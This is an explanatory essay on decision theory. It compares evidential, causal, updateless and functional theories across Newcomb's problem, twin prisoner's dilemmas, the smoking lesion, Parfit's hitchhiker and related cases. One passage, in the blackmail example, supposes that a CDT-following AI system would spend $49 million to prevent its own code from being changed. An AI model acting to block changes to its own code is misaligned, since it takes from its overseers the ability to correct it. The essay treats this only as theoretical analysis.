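The comparison also assumes that the predictor gives the same forecasts for any two theories that prescribe the same act. Sjölander points out that a theory that randomises may beat both EDT and CDT. For example, if the predictor expects two-boxing only from agents who two-box more than half the time, an agent who two-boxes exactly half the time earns an average of $1,000,500.

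A defender of CDT can accept all of this. The policy-maker's choice of what to teach causes the predictions, so under CDT the policy-maker should promote one-boxing, but each student should still take both boxes once the predictor has finished. Sjölander adds a precise standard for comparing theories, but it belongs to someone who acts before the prediction. A two-boxer can deny that an agent standing in front of the boxes should adopt it.

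### The agent as part of the reading

Followers of CDT may have a reason to one-box without choosing a policy. Omega might read the code by simulating the agent facing the boxes. If the simulation is good enough, an agent facing the boxes can't tell whether it is real or simulated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is among those who have suggested this.

If the agent is the simulated one, its choice causes Omega to fill the opaque box or leave it empty, so one-boxing gains $1,000,000. If it is the real one, one-boxing loses $1,000. Cooper and colleagues give the result for an agent that thinks the two equally likely:

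0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

CDT now recommends one-boxing by this margin, and it would still recommend one-boxing whenever the agent's credence that it is being simulated is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. The agent is again unsure whether Omega has finished reading its code, this time because its own deliberation may be part of that reading.

The argument also works with transparent boxes, where Omega has to simulate how the agent would respond to a full box. An agent that sees the million may therefore be in the simulation. Suppose Omega makes no mistakes. If the agent expects to one-box, one simulated agent and one real agent see a full box, and one-boxing again gains $499,500. If it expects to two-box, no real agent sees a full box, so it must be simulated, and one-boxing gains $1,000,000.

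The causal calculation can match the updateless one even in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, Omega simulates the agent being told that it landed tails. An agent that hears this is equally likely to be the simulated agent in the heads case or the real one in the tails case, so paying is worth 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $1 = $4.50.

The figures agree, but the reasoning differs. Under UCDT, the policy influences both the prediction and the act. Cooper and colleagues point out that in the simulation argument, the agent influences only one of these and doesn't know which.

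The argument requires the simulated agent to care about the real agent's money. Cooper and colleagues build this into their definition of a decision problem, where a single utility function values how the whole episode ends. A simulated agent that cared only about what happened to itself would gain nothing from a million dollars paid to somebody else. It would be indifferent if it knew it was simulated, so the chance of being real would lead it to two-box. But a little concern is enough. If a dollar to the real agent is worth w dollars to the simulated one, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated should one-box whenever w is above 0.001.

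Omega must also do something that the agent could mistake for its own situation. A predictor who looks up a participant's age and course grades doesn't run anything that resembles the participant's deliberation. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if a prediction is certain to match the agent's choice, the agent should perhaps identify with it anyway, on the view that only behaviour or function matters. Those who think that being a particular entity requires more than matching behaviour will reject this suggestion, and will therefore reject the simulation argument when the predictor doesn't simulate the agent.

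### How likely the agent is to be simulated

The credence the agent should have is less clear when the predictor is imperfect. Cooper and colleagues consider a predictor who is 75% accurate. Before the prediction, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of $251,000. They model this predictor with a coin toss. On heads, he fills the box at random, and on tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent one-boxes.

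There is one agent on heads, the real one, and two on tails. This is the structure of the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice without remembering the other occasion. "Halfers" say that waking up provides no evidence about the coin, so the probability of heads remains 1/2. "Thirders" give each possible waking the same weight, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

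For the agent facing the boxes, halfers divide the remaining 1/2 between the two agents on tails, so its credence in being simulated is 1/4. For thirders, it is 1/3. The corresponding gains from one-boxing are:

Halfers: 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250

Thirders: 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000 ≈ $332,667

Thirders and halfers both one-box with these prizes, so they don't need to settle their dispute unless the predictor is barely better than chance. Let t be the probability that he runs the simulation, which makes his accuracy (1 + t)/2. For thirders, the credence in being simulated is t/(1 + t), and one-boxing is better when t is above 1/1,000. That is an accuracy of 50.05%, the same threshold at which one-boxing becomes the better policy before the prediction. For halfers, the credence is t/2 and the accuracy threshold is about 50.10%. Between the two thresholds, a halfer who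 follows CDT two-boxes even though one-boxing was the better policy.

Cooper and colleagues build on thirding because Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1997 that CDT combined with thirding always permits the best policy in problems where the only connection is through exact copies of the agent.

### What the simulation approach can and can't guarantee

Cooper and colleagues ask whether that result extends to any prediction that depends on an agent's policy. They allow the agent to randomise and describe the predictor as a function from the agent's probabilities to the predictor's. If the predictor simulates a fixed number of acts and responds to what he sees, the function is a polynomial and the result carries over directly. They then extend the result to every differentiable function, which roughly means that the predictor responds smoothly to small changes in the agent's probabilities.

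The most general version doesn't need a model of simulations. In it, the agent's credence that it is the prediction depends on how strongly the prediction responds to the agent's policy. Critics may object that these beliefs seem chosen only to produce the right answer. Cooper and colleagues say openly that they are looking for beliefs that would justify good policies.

In each case, they prove that the best policy is ratifiable, meaning that an agent that expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. Other policies may be ratifiable too, because ratifiability requires only that expected utility not slope upward in any direction from the policy. This can be true even at a minimum, where the slope is zero.

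Suppose Omega runs three simulations and predicts whatever most of them choose. An agent that expects to two-box reasons that, if it is in a simulation, the other two simulations will two-box anyway, so its own choice can't change the majority. If it is real, two-boxing gains $1,000. It therefore two-boxes and leaves with $1,000. One-boxing about 99.98% of the time is also ratifiable and earns slightly over $1,000,000. CDT permits both policies but gives an agent following the first no way to switch to the second. UCDT compares the policies directly and picks the second. Cooper and colleagues give a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one ratifiable policy is the worst available.

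Their approach fails when the predictor doesn't respond smoothly. In their example, a demon poisons a bottle of wine if it predicts that the agent will drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking clean wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100, so the best policy is never to drink.

An agent that expects to follow this policy can be sure that the wine is clean. If it is the real agent, drinking gains it 1. If it is part of the demon's prediction, its choice makes no difference, because the real agent won't drink whether or not the wine is poisoned. So under CDT it should drink, and the best policy is not ratifiable. Cooper and colleagues prove that no theory of self-locating belief can fix this if the theory meets two modest conditions. It must assign some credence to being each exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to situations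 that can't arise.

No finite number of simulated acts could implement the demon's rule, since an agent might drink one time in a billion, but a predictor with the source code could read the probability directly. UCDT handles this case if the intervention comes before the demon reads the code. Installing a policy of drinking with probability q then causes the demon to poison the wine whenever q is above zero, so the policy is worth −100q, and the agent does best never to drink.

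## Where the two versions disagree

UEDT and UCDT gave the same values for the transparent boxes because nothing in that problem influences the policy. They can disagree when some factor influences both the policy and the agent's prospects. Having the policy is then evidence of a benefit that the policy doesn't cause.

Suppose the benefit is worth V dollars, and policy A, which tends to go with it, costs c dollars more than policy B. If cost and benefit simply add up, UEDT prefers A when

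V × [P(benefit | A) − P(benefit | B)] > c

UCDT replaces A and B with do(A) and do(B). If neither policy causes the benefit, the two probabilities are equal and UCDT prefers B. In that case, the theories disagree when the difference between the conditional probabilities is greater than c/V. One example is the earlier case in which Omega reads the code before the earlier self can change it.

### A twin running the same code

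In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the other player is a twin who reasons exactly the same way. Here the twin is a second machine with the same source code. The two can't communicate, and each cares only about its own money.

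| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

When an agent following UEDT supposes that it has a policy of cooperating, it also supposes that its twin does. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000, so the agent cooperates.

UCDT considers the effect of installing a policy in one machine while leaving the other unchanged. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is worth p × $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000 more, so UCDT recommends defecting. Neither player observes anything before choosing, so ordinary EDT gives the same recommendation as UEDT here, and ordinary CDT gives the same one as UCDT.

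The twin prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the two have the same structure. Yet UCDT one-boxes when the box is opaque and defects against a twin, because Omega reads the code after the new policy is in place, while the twin runs a copy made earlier. The twin therefore resembles a predictor that read the code before the policy changed.

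UEDT can cooperate even if the players' choices don't always match. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives 1, defecting against a cooperator gives 3, and cooperating with a defector gives 0. Suppose the opponent has a 90% chance of making the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. UEDT cooperates if the chance of a match is above 75% with these payoffs, or above 50.05% with the dollar payoffs.

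The usual argument for defecting is that it dominates cooperating, meaning that it gives the agent a better outcome whatever the twin does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison holds the twin's act fixed while changing the agent's, so it relies on outcomes that can't occur if both machines work properly. They compare it to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. In their view, each way of imagining alternative acts has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't settle which way is right.

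One argument for UCDT's answer is that a programmer who could change one machine after the copying, and leave the other alone, should make that machine defect. Soares and Fallenstein accept this and deny only that an agent facing its copy is in the programmer's position.

### Changing the shared code

MacDermott and colleagues draw the twin problem with the source code as a common cause of both machines' policies. Each machine compiles the code, translating it into a program it can run. UCDT's recommendation depends on what the intervention changes.

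| What the intervention changes | Effect on the twin | UCDT's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The compiled program in one machine | None | Defect |
| The source code, before anyone copies it | The twin gets the new code | Cooperate |

Both are ordinary physical interventions. In the second, a policy of cooperating causes the twin to cooperate, so that policy is worth $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for defecting.

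MacDermott and colleagues also describe a "logical" intervention, which changes how the source code compiles everywhere. It treats the code's behaviour as one abstract variable that determines what every machine running it does. On this view, the agent's policy affects the twin's even if the copying took place long ago, so cooperating is again better. They define UCDT using physical causation, so they list it as defecting.

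A blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein shows that the difference can be expensive. A researcher obtains the original source code of a wealthy AI system and predicts its behaviour perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher is cautious and releases the virus only if the system would pay. The system can rewrite itself after the researcher gets the code but before the researcher releases the virus.

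Under UEDT, refusing costs nothing, because the researcher foresees it and never releases the virus, while paying costs $100 million, so UEDT refuses. But if UCDT places its intervention after the researcher gets the code, the probability of release is a fixed q. Refusing then costs q × $150 million and paying costs q × $100 million, so UCDT pays. Soares and Fallenstein add that a follower of CDT might spend $49 million to prevent a change to its code that would make it refuse.

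### The smoking lesion

In the cases so far, the agent has done better by counting the extra correlation. The standard case against counting it is the smoking lesion, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. People with the lesion get fatal cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

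As with petting the kitten, CDT recommends smoking, and EDT advises against it if the act is evidence of the lesion. Not having the lesion raises the chance of avoiding cancer by 98 percentage points, which is worth $980,000. EDT therefore advises against smoking if the probability of having the lesion is more than about 0.1 percentage points higher given smoking than given not smoking.

UEDT's recommendation depends on how the lesion leads to smoking. Suppose the lesion produces an urge to smoke and has no effect on the agent's code. The agent can observe the urge, so it can adopt the policy of smoking only when it feels the urge. Agents with this policy have the lesion as often as agents that never smoke, so the policy is not evidence of the lesion, even though an agent that smokes under it probably has the lesion. UEDT and UCDT both recommend smoking when the urge is present.

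Now suppose the lesion affects whether agents smoke by affecting their policy. Half of all agents have the lesion, and 80% of them have a policy of smoking, compared with 20% of agents without the lesion. For simplicity, assume that everyone would enjoy smoking. An agent with a policy of smoking then has an 80% chance of having the lesion and a 20.6% chance of avoiding cancer. An agent with a policy of refraining has a 20% chance of having the lesion and a 79.4% chance of avoiding cancer.

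| Policy | Value under UEDT | Value under UCDT |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $207,000 | $501,000 |
| Refrain | $794,000 | $500,000 |

UEDT refrains from smoking and UCDT smokes. UCDT assigns both policies the overall 50% chance of avoiding cancer, because installing a policy would not add or remove a lesion.

UEDT's advice probably doesn't help anyone here. If everybody followed it, the lesion would be as common as before and the average result would be $500,000, compared with $501,000 if everybody smoked. With twins, however, a population of UEDT followers ends up richer than one of UCDT followers.

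Universal adoption would also destroy the correlation, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out for EDT. If nobody in a population of EDT followers smokes, smoking can't be correlated with the lesion in that population. The problem therefore works only if the statistics come from people who choose in some other way and the agent doesn't realise this. They call the problem "badly confused" and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

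Asking what an agent would precommit to do also distinguishes the smoking lesion problem from Newcomb's problem. The forum post *An explanation of decision theories* notes that agents following either EDT or CDT would rewrite themselves to one-box, but would also rewrite themselves to smoke if they could do so before it was settled whether they had the lesion. At that stage, planning to smoke is not evidence of having the lesion.

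### The tickle defence

Many defenders of EDT deny that it forbids smoking. Eells's tickle defence, which didn't help with the termite letter, is more promising here, because the agent can feel the urge to smoke (the "tickle") before it acts. The post *On the Smoking Lesion, P(Cancer\|Smoking) != P(Cancer), by hypothesis* includes a simple example, in which most people with the lesion enjoy smoking, most people without it find smoking disgusting, and the lesion affects smoking only through this taste. For an agent that notices its own taste,

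P(lesion | taste, smoke) = P(lesion | taste, refrain)

EDT then recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it.

UEDT doesn't need this defence if the lesion doesn't affect the agent's policy, but it can't always use the defence if the lesion does. Suppose the lesion causes an urge, and the urge makes the agent's code more likely to contain a policy of smoking. EDT conditions on the urge and smokes. UEDT leaves the urge out of its calculation, so a policy of smoking is still evidence of the lesion, and UEDT refrains. UEDT would smoke only if the earlier self were allowed to know about the urge. An updateless theory can therefore be misled by a correlation that doesn't mislead ordinary EDT.

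The defence also assumes that agents know their own desires. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a blog post about a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, says there is no good reason why a rational agent must have full information about them. Yudkowsky and Soares model the lesion as giving the agent one of two utility functions, and the agent cannot find out which. They agree with Eells's objection that this kind of uncertainty is contrived.

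Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which the gene also affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. The act would then give further evidence about the gene even after the agent had noticed the intention. Ahmed replies that the agent chooses only whether to try to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the gene. The forum post *Is EDT correct?* argues similarly about an agent that sometimes ignores its own reasoning and acts on impulse. Such an agent should regard itself as choosing the conclusion of its reasoning, even though its final act may correlate with many things.

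Some philosophers have used models of deliberation to argue that introspection can't remove the correlation. Huttegger argues in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that introspection can remove it if the agent deliberates in a suitable way, though he calls his proposal modest.

If the defence applies too widely, it removes EDT's reason to one-box, because an agent that already knows its own inclinations may learn nothing more about the prediction from its act. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation between staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the funder Open Philanthropy, Abram Demski says that the act remains evidence, and EDT one-boxes, if Omega can predict the agent better than the agent can predict itself. Otherwise, he says, EDT eventually learns to two-box.

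An agent can't notice a tickle if the outside cause fixes its decision directly. *Did EDT get it right all along?*, a forum post that defends EDT, describes such a case. Omega tosses a coin before creating the agent. On heads, Omega creates an agent that will one-box and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box. On tails, Omega creates one that will two-box and leaves the box empty. Under UEDT, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,000. If UCDT intervenes after the toss, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.

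The post argues that one-boxing is correct because one-boxers certainly get the million. A commenter objects that the coin flip determines what the agent does, leaving the agent no decision to make. If teachers of rival theories each raised one heads child and one tails child, every teacher would have one rich pupil and one poor one. Agents in this problem do average $500,500 whatever anyone teaches them. The post's author replies that physics determines everyone's choices, so the agent is no less free here than in Newcomb's problem. That may be true, but unlike the prediction in Newcomb's problem, the coin flip doesn't depend on how the agent reasons.

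### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed as an alternative to both EDT and CDT, is meant to count the correlation with the twin and ignore the correlation with the lesion. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function. It considers what would happen if the function returned a different output everywhere it runs, and in that hypothetical it changes everything that depends on the output.

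Their rule is to choose the act that maximises

E[U | do(the function's output for this observation = act)]

The observation determines which output the agent considers changing, but the agent doesn't use it to rule out other possibilities. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer a formulation that compares whole policies. MacDermott and colleagues give one, E[U | do(policy)]. UCDT has the same formula, but here the causal model includes logical effects as well as physical ones.

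Against the twin, changing the function's output changes both players' acts, so FDT cooperates. Changing the output also changes the prediction of an Omega that has already read the code, because that prediction depends on what the function returns. The lesion doesn't calculate what the agent will decide, so changing the output doesn't affect it, and FDT smokes.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this kind of dependence "subjunctive" and distinguish it from correlation. Suppose a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo are both pink by coincidence. If the owner of the first had bought a green one, the second would still be pink. But their answers to the same sum are subjunctively dependent, because both calculators carry out the same calculation.

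Logical causation and updatelessness account for different choices in FDT. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an updateful version of FDT would still cooperate with the twin but would take both boxes after seeing the million. UCDT defects against the twin and takes only the box with the million.

The main difficulty with FDT is saying what would follow if a function returned something it doesn't return. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so supposing a different output is like supposing that a sum has a different answer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider asking instead what would happen if the agent used a different function. But the predictor has modelled the actual function, so the agent would also have to imagine the predictor treating that function as if it behaved like the new one, which raises the original difficulty again.

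They respond that people reason sensibly about unproved mathematical claims all the time, including false ones, and that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Their rule doesn't resolve it, because it takes a graph of the logical dependences as given. They say that how to learn that graph from observation and experiment is perhaps the theory's largest open problem.

### UEDT as a substitute

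MacDermott and colleagues consider UEDT "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT, for making decisions and for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems. As far as they can tell, the two disagree only in problems that philosophers suspect are poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. UEDT also needs much less information than FDT. With two identical machines, it needs only the fact that their choices match, which someone could learn by watching many such pairs.

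An agent using FDT needs to know what would happen under a logical intervention. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain how an agent could discover this, even in principle. An experimenter could install new code in both twins and record the results, but this physical intervention on two machines wouldn't show how the output of one independently written program depends logically on the output of another.

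The difference matters in practice when agents resemble each other only partly. In the MIRI and Open Philanthropy conversation, Nick Beckstead asks how to estimate the number of votes his decision to vote brings his candidate. Demski answers that he would ask how strongly other people's decisions correlate with his, perhaps after setting aside some of what he knows. An agent can use this evidential method without first deciding whether other voters run the same function.

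The case for substitution is weaker when the data come from agents unlike the deciding agent. A table of smokers and lesions may be accurate for the general population and still mislead a UEDT agent whose policy arose differently. The agent then needs to know why the correlation exists, which is the kind of information UEDT was supposed not to need.

### Dai's updateless decision theory

Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT) differs from both UEDT and UCDT because it treats the agent as an algorithm, whereas they can treat it as a single physical machine. If two machines run the agent's code S, UDT evaluates each choice as one that both machines make, so it cooperates with the twin. UEDT also cooperates, but only because one machine's policy is evidence of the other's. UCDT evaluates a change to only one machine's policy.

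In the same conversation, Scott Garrabrant separates three choices: whether a theory is evidential or causal, whether it is updateful or updateless, and whether it identifies the agent with a physical object or an algorithm. UDT is updateless and identifies the agent with an algorithm. MacDermott and colleagues say that Dai intended UDT to be evidential as well, but they think its notion of dependence is closer to FDT's. Soares reports that Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of causal graphs and hopes instead for a way to condition on uncertain logical facts.

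UDT and UEDT disagree about the lesion problem, at least in the usual reading. The part of the world that determines whether the agent has the lesion doesn't run S, so returning "smoke" makes no difference to it. UEDT takes the correlation into account if the agent's policy is correlated with the lesion. The coin that creates the agent is harder to classify. *Did EDT get it right all along?* cites the view that UDT disregards anything that has already written part of the agent's code and would therefore two-box. A commenter there thinks UDT would one-box, because the problem description implies that one-boxers find the million. UDT has no agreed formal definition that would settle this.

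Garrabrant thinks the choice between evidential and causal theories may stop mattering for an ideal reasoner once it identifies with its algorithm, but that no real agent is ideal. In *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform*, DiGiovanni asks why so many people are confident of the algorithmic view. Cooperating with an exact copy doesn't establish that view, because someone who identifies with a physical object and follows evidential decision theory will also cooperate.

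### The verdicts side by side

In the table, UCDT's intervention happens before Omega reads the code unless stated otherwise. In the twin case, it changes only one machine. Where the lesion shapes the policy, the agent can't detect the lesion's influence.

| Problem | EDT | CDT | UEDT | UCDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque second box | One-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
| Transparent second box, seen full | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | One-box | One-box |
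| Transparent second box, seen full; Omega read the code before the earlier self could commit | Two-box | Two-box | One-box | Two-box | One-box |
| Twin with the same code | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Lesion causes only an urge the agent can feel | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Lesion shapes the policy | Refrain | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke | Smoke |

Agents that follow UEDT do better against twins and early predictors than those that follow UCDT, and they can learn what they need by observation alone. UEDT's advice also doesn't depend on finding a moment when someone could have changed the agent's code. UEDT is therefore more useful when predictors or copies respond to how the agent reasons, but less trustworthy when the correlation comes from something like the lesion.

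UCDT counts only what a change of policy would bring about, so the lesion can't distort its estimates, which an experimenter can test by assigning policies at random. Its weakness is that the answer depends on where the intervention goes. If the intervention comes before the copying or the reading, UCDT gives the same verdicts as FDT in every row, without any theory of logical effects. This doesn't work for two independently written programs that happen to compute the same function. They have no shared code to change, so UCDT defects. FDT cooperates, and so does UEDT given evidence that the programs' choices match.

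## Whether to follow a commitment never made

Suppose an agent sees the million, but nobody ever offered it a contract or a chance to rewrite its code. To follow UEDT or UCDT, it must give up $1,000 that it can see to honor a commitment it never made.

### What the results of a disposition show

Omega responds only to what the code would do on seeing a full box, so an agent that reliably acts as it would have committed to act does as well as one that actually committed.

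This shows that the disposition pays, but not yet that an agent in front of a full box should leave the thousand. The disposition pays because Omega finds it when reading the agent's code, so the agent must already have it then. Suppose the original code would have taken both boxes, Omega misread it and filled the box anyway, and a technician then installed a program that leaves the thousand. The agent gets $1,000,000 instead of $1,001,000 and gains nothing in return.

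An agent that changes its mind by thinking had the new disposition all along, without knowing it. Suppose it has always taken whatever money it could see, but on seeing the million it works through the case for choosing by policy and finds it convincing. Omega ran the same code on the same input, so it foresaw the change of mind. If the agent changes its mind only because someone hands it a book after Omega has examined it, and Omega didn't foresee the book, the disposition came too late to affect Omega's prediction.

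### Parfit's hitchhiker

An example from Derek Parfit, an early opponent of Gauthier's view, shows more vividly what a person gives up by following through. A hitchhiker with no cash will die in the desert unless a passing driver takes him to the city. The driver is selfish and very good at predicting people. He will take the hitchhiker only if he expects the hitchhiker to withdraw $10,000 on arrival and hand it over. Once they reach the city, the driver cannot make him pay.

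Say the hitchhiker values his life at $10 million and the driver is right 99% of the time. Before the driver decides, the two policies are worth:

Pay on arrival: 0.99 × ($10,000,000 − $10,000) = $9,890,100

Refuse on arrival: 0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

UEDT therefore recommends paying, as does UCDT if its intervention comes before the driver makes his forecast. But once the hitchhiker is in the city, his life has already been saved and paying only makes him $10,000 poorer, so EDT and CDT both recommend keeping the money. The driver usually foresees this and leaves people who follow either theory in the desert.

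Many people feel that he should pay, but gratitude or a promise may explain the feeling. To set these aside, we can replace the driver with an unfeeling machine designed to get him to burn the money in the street. Burning it benefits nobody, though the figures stay the same.

In the desert, the hitchhiker would gladly put on a device that would blow off his arm if he failed to pay. Paying would then be the right choice even under EDT and CDT. But needing the device seems wasteful, and he would do better to be someone who simply pays. That is a good reason to learn to keep commitments while still in the desert. A hitchhiker who reaches the city without having learned to do so, because the driver misjudged him, can accept all this and still ask what he would gain by paying the $10,000.

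### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Advocates of updateless theories can answer that, in Parfit's hitchhiker, people who question whether to follow a commitment they never made tend to die in the desert. This is the "why ain'cha rich?" argument again, and its strength depends on which agents we compare.

If Omega meets equal numbers of agents that would leave the thousand and agents that would take it, about 99% of those that find the box full will leave the thousand. The few that take it get $1,001,000 each, more than anyone else. Among agents that see the same boxes, two-boxers are always $1,000 richer. But if we compare agents by their code, those that leave the thousand are far richer on average. A two-boxer thinks the first comparison is the relevant one because the agent is choosing an act, and the contents of the box are part of its situation.

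Gibbard and Harper's reply, that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, belongs with the first comparison. Meacham notes that followers of EDT won't accept it, because they hold that an act is rational if the agent can expect it to bring a reward. But when both boxes are transparent, EDT itself recommends the act associated with ending up poor, so its followers need Gibbard and Harper's reply too.

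Meacham also explains why the complaint is more than envy. A theory's followers can expect ahead of time that they would generally end up richer if they chose one act, yet they will choose the other, so they fail to meet their own standard. A two-boxer can reply that the earlier judgement was about how to influence Omega, or at least how to be someone Omega rewards, and that the question has changed now that the box is full. Anyone who rejects this reply has to hold that a good theory shouldn't recommend acts its followers would have paid to prevent themselves from choosing.

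### The Binding Principle

In a 2004 paper on infinite decisions, Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested a way to admit that the results are bad without blaming the theory. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one over two minutes. Eating a piece is worth its size to her, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

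Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, accepting any one piece makes her slightly better off and can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. If each decision is independent of the rest, she should accept every piece according to both EDT and CDT, and she ends up at −9. If she could bind herself, she could accept the first hundred pieces and stop, which would give her nearly the whole apple and keep her in Eden.

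Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that Eve's theory is fine and that she merely lacks the useful ability to bind herself. Meacham turns their suggestion into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

The principle would excuse EDT in the transparent-box problem, because an EDT follower who could bind herself would do so before looking. It would also excuse EDT's losses on the baseball bets. It doesn't fully excuse CDT, because a CDT follower gains nothing by binding himself if the predictor made her forecast before he was born. Accepting the principle would therefore strengthen the "why ain'cha rich?" argument for EDT over CDT.

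Meacham rejects the principle because an agent who can bind herself has more acts available and so faces a different decision problem. Telling Eve that she would be all right if she could bind herself is telling her that she would be all right in some other situation.

He compares this with a defence of CDT in the Death in Damascus case. A man must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, and he will die if he goes to the city that Death has predicted. Once he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think Death will be there, so CDT favours Damascus, and vice versa. Some defenders of CDT point out that the instability disappears if he can toss a coin that Death can't predict. The coin would also raise his chance of survival to 50%. But this doesn't help a man without a coin. Omniscience would help him too, but nobody thinks a theory can therefore give bad advice to people who aren't omniscient.

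Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that it would be unfair to hold a bad result against any particular theory if *no* theory could avoid it without binding. But his own cohesive decision theory avoids these results. It permits Eve to stop after some finite number of pieces, and its evidential version recommends leaving the thousand when the other box is full. The bad results therefore count against EDT and CDT, though he allows that one of them might still be the best theory overall.

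The argument is stronger for the apple than for the boxes. Nobody in the story predicts Eve's choices or rewards irrationality, and her own acts lead to her expulsion, so Gibbard and Harper's reply doesn't apply. With the boxes, a two-boxer can deny that being poor is a bad result of the theory, and so needs no excuse. Eve's case supports choosing a whole plan and keeping to it, but because she learns nothing unexpected along the way, it doesn't test whether an agent should set aside what it has seen.

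### Two-boxing with realistic predictors

Neal defends two-boxing by asking how a predictor could work. He discusses a story by Christopher Viger and co-authors about Cassandra, an oracle who is right 99% of the time. Cassandra's only question to one contestant is whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000. Neal thinks she chose well, though the story seems to make fun of her. She knew that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes and that Cassandra had asked her nothing else, so she could work out that the opaque box was empty. Taking only that box would have left her with nothing.

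Neal thinks this makes the story a version of the transparent-box problem, in which advocates of EDT and CDT widely agree on taking both boxes. In a proper Newcomb problem, the contestant must be unable to work out the prediction. Neal recommends two-boxing there too, as long as the predictor only sorts people into categories.

UCDT supports his conclusion about predictors of this kind. Installing a one-boxing policy in the contestant wouldn't change what she studies, so it wouldn't change what Cassandra puts in the box. UEDT also supports his conclusion in the original story if the earlier self already knew what the contestant studies and what Cassandra asks, because the contestant's policy then provides no further evidence about the prediction. If the earlier self doesn't know which category the predictor will use, the policy may still be evidence, and UEDT may recommend one-boxing.

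William MacAskill makes a related point in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor could do better than chance by asking people where they come from. She wouldn't be running anything like their decision procedure, so on the most natural reading FDT would recommend two-boxing. MacAskill regards this as a problem for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

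Neal's argument for two-boxing doesn't extend to an Omega that runs the agent's source code. Neal recommends one-boxing on causal grounds if the predictor simulates a person's thoughts, because the person deciding might be the simulation. His standard problem also has human participants and an opaque second box, so his argument doesn't settle whether a program that can see the million should leave the thousand.

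### Initial credences and present acts

Several people raised a more direct objection with Meacham, asking why an agent should choose what seems reasonable according to her initial credences when she now has better ones.

Meacham replies that the complaint is hard to state without assuming its conclusion. If "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current credences, the objection presupposes standard decision theory. If it means whatever cohesive decision theory prescribes, an agent who follows that theory is doing what is reasonable given her current credences, since those credences are part of the input to her strategy. If the objector is asking why anyone should believe the theory, Meacham answers that we are justified in doing so to the extent that its advice is intuitively correct.

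In an example from MacAskill, someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tastes both and finds that she prefers hummus. He thinks a theory that judges choices by the prior would have her choose avocado. In a comment under his post, Abram Demski replies that the best policy according to the prior is to take whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer, so she would choose hummus.

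The objection therefore has force only when the best policy requires a different act from the one that is best now. Meacham's reply shows that the objection can't settle those cases by itself. But he rests his theory on intuitions about advice, so any case in which the advice seems terrible is a potential counterexample.

### A bomb in the free box

MacAskill describes such a case, called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there if and only if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and she left a note saying that she had predicted Right. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. The agent is the last person in the universe, is happy, and will never meet another predictor.

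To compare policies, suppose that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb, and that the agent always takes Left when it is empty. Let V be the amount of money whose loss would be as bad as burning to death.

| Policy on seeing a bomb | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong (1 in 10²⁴) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, no cost | Bomb, burns to death | V ÷ 10²⁴ |
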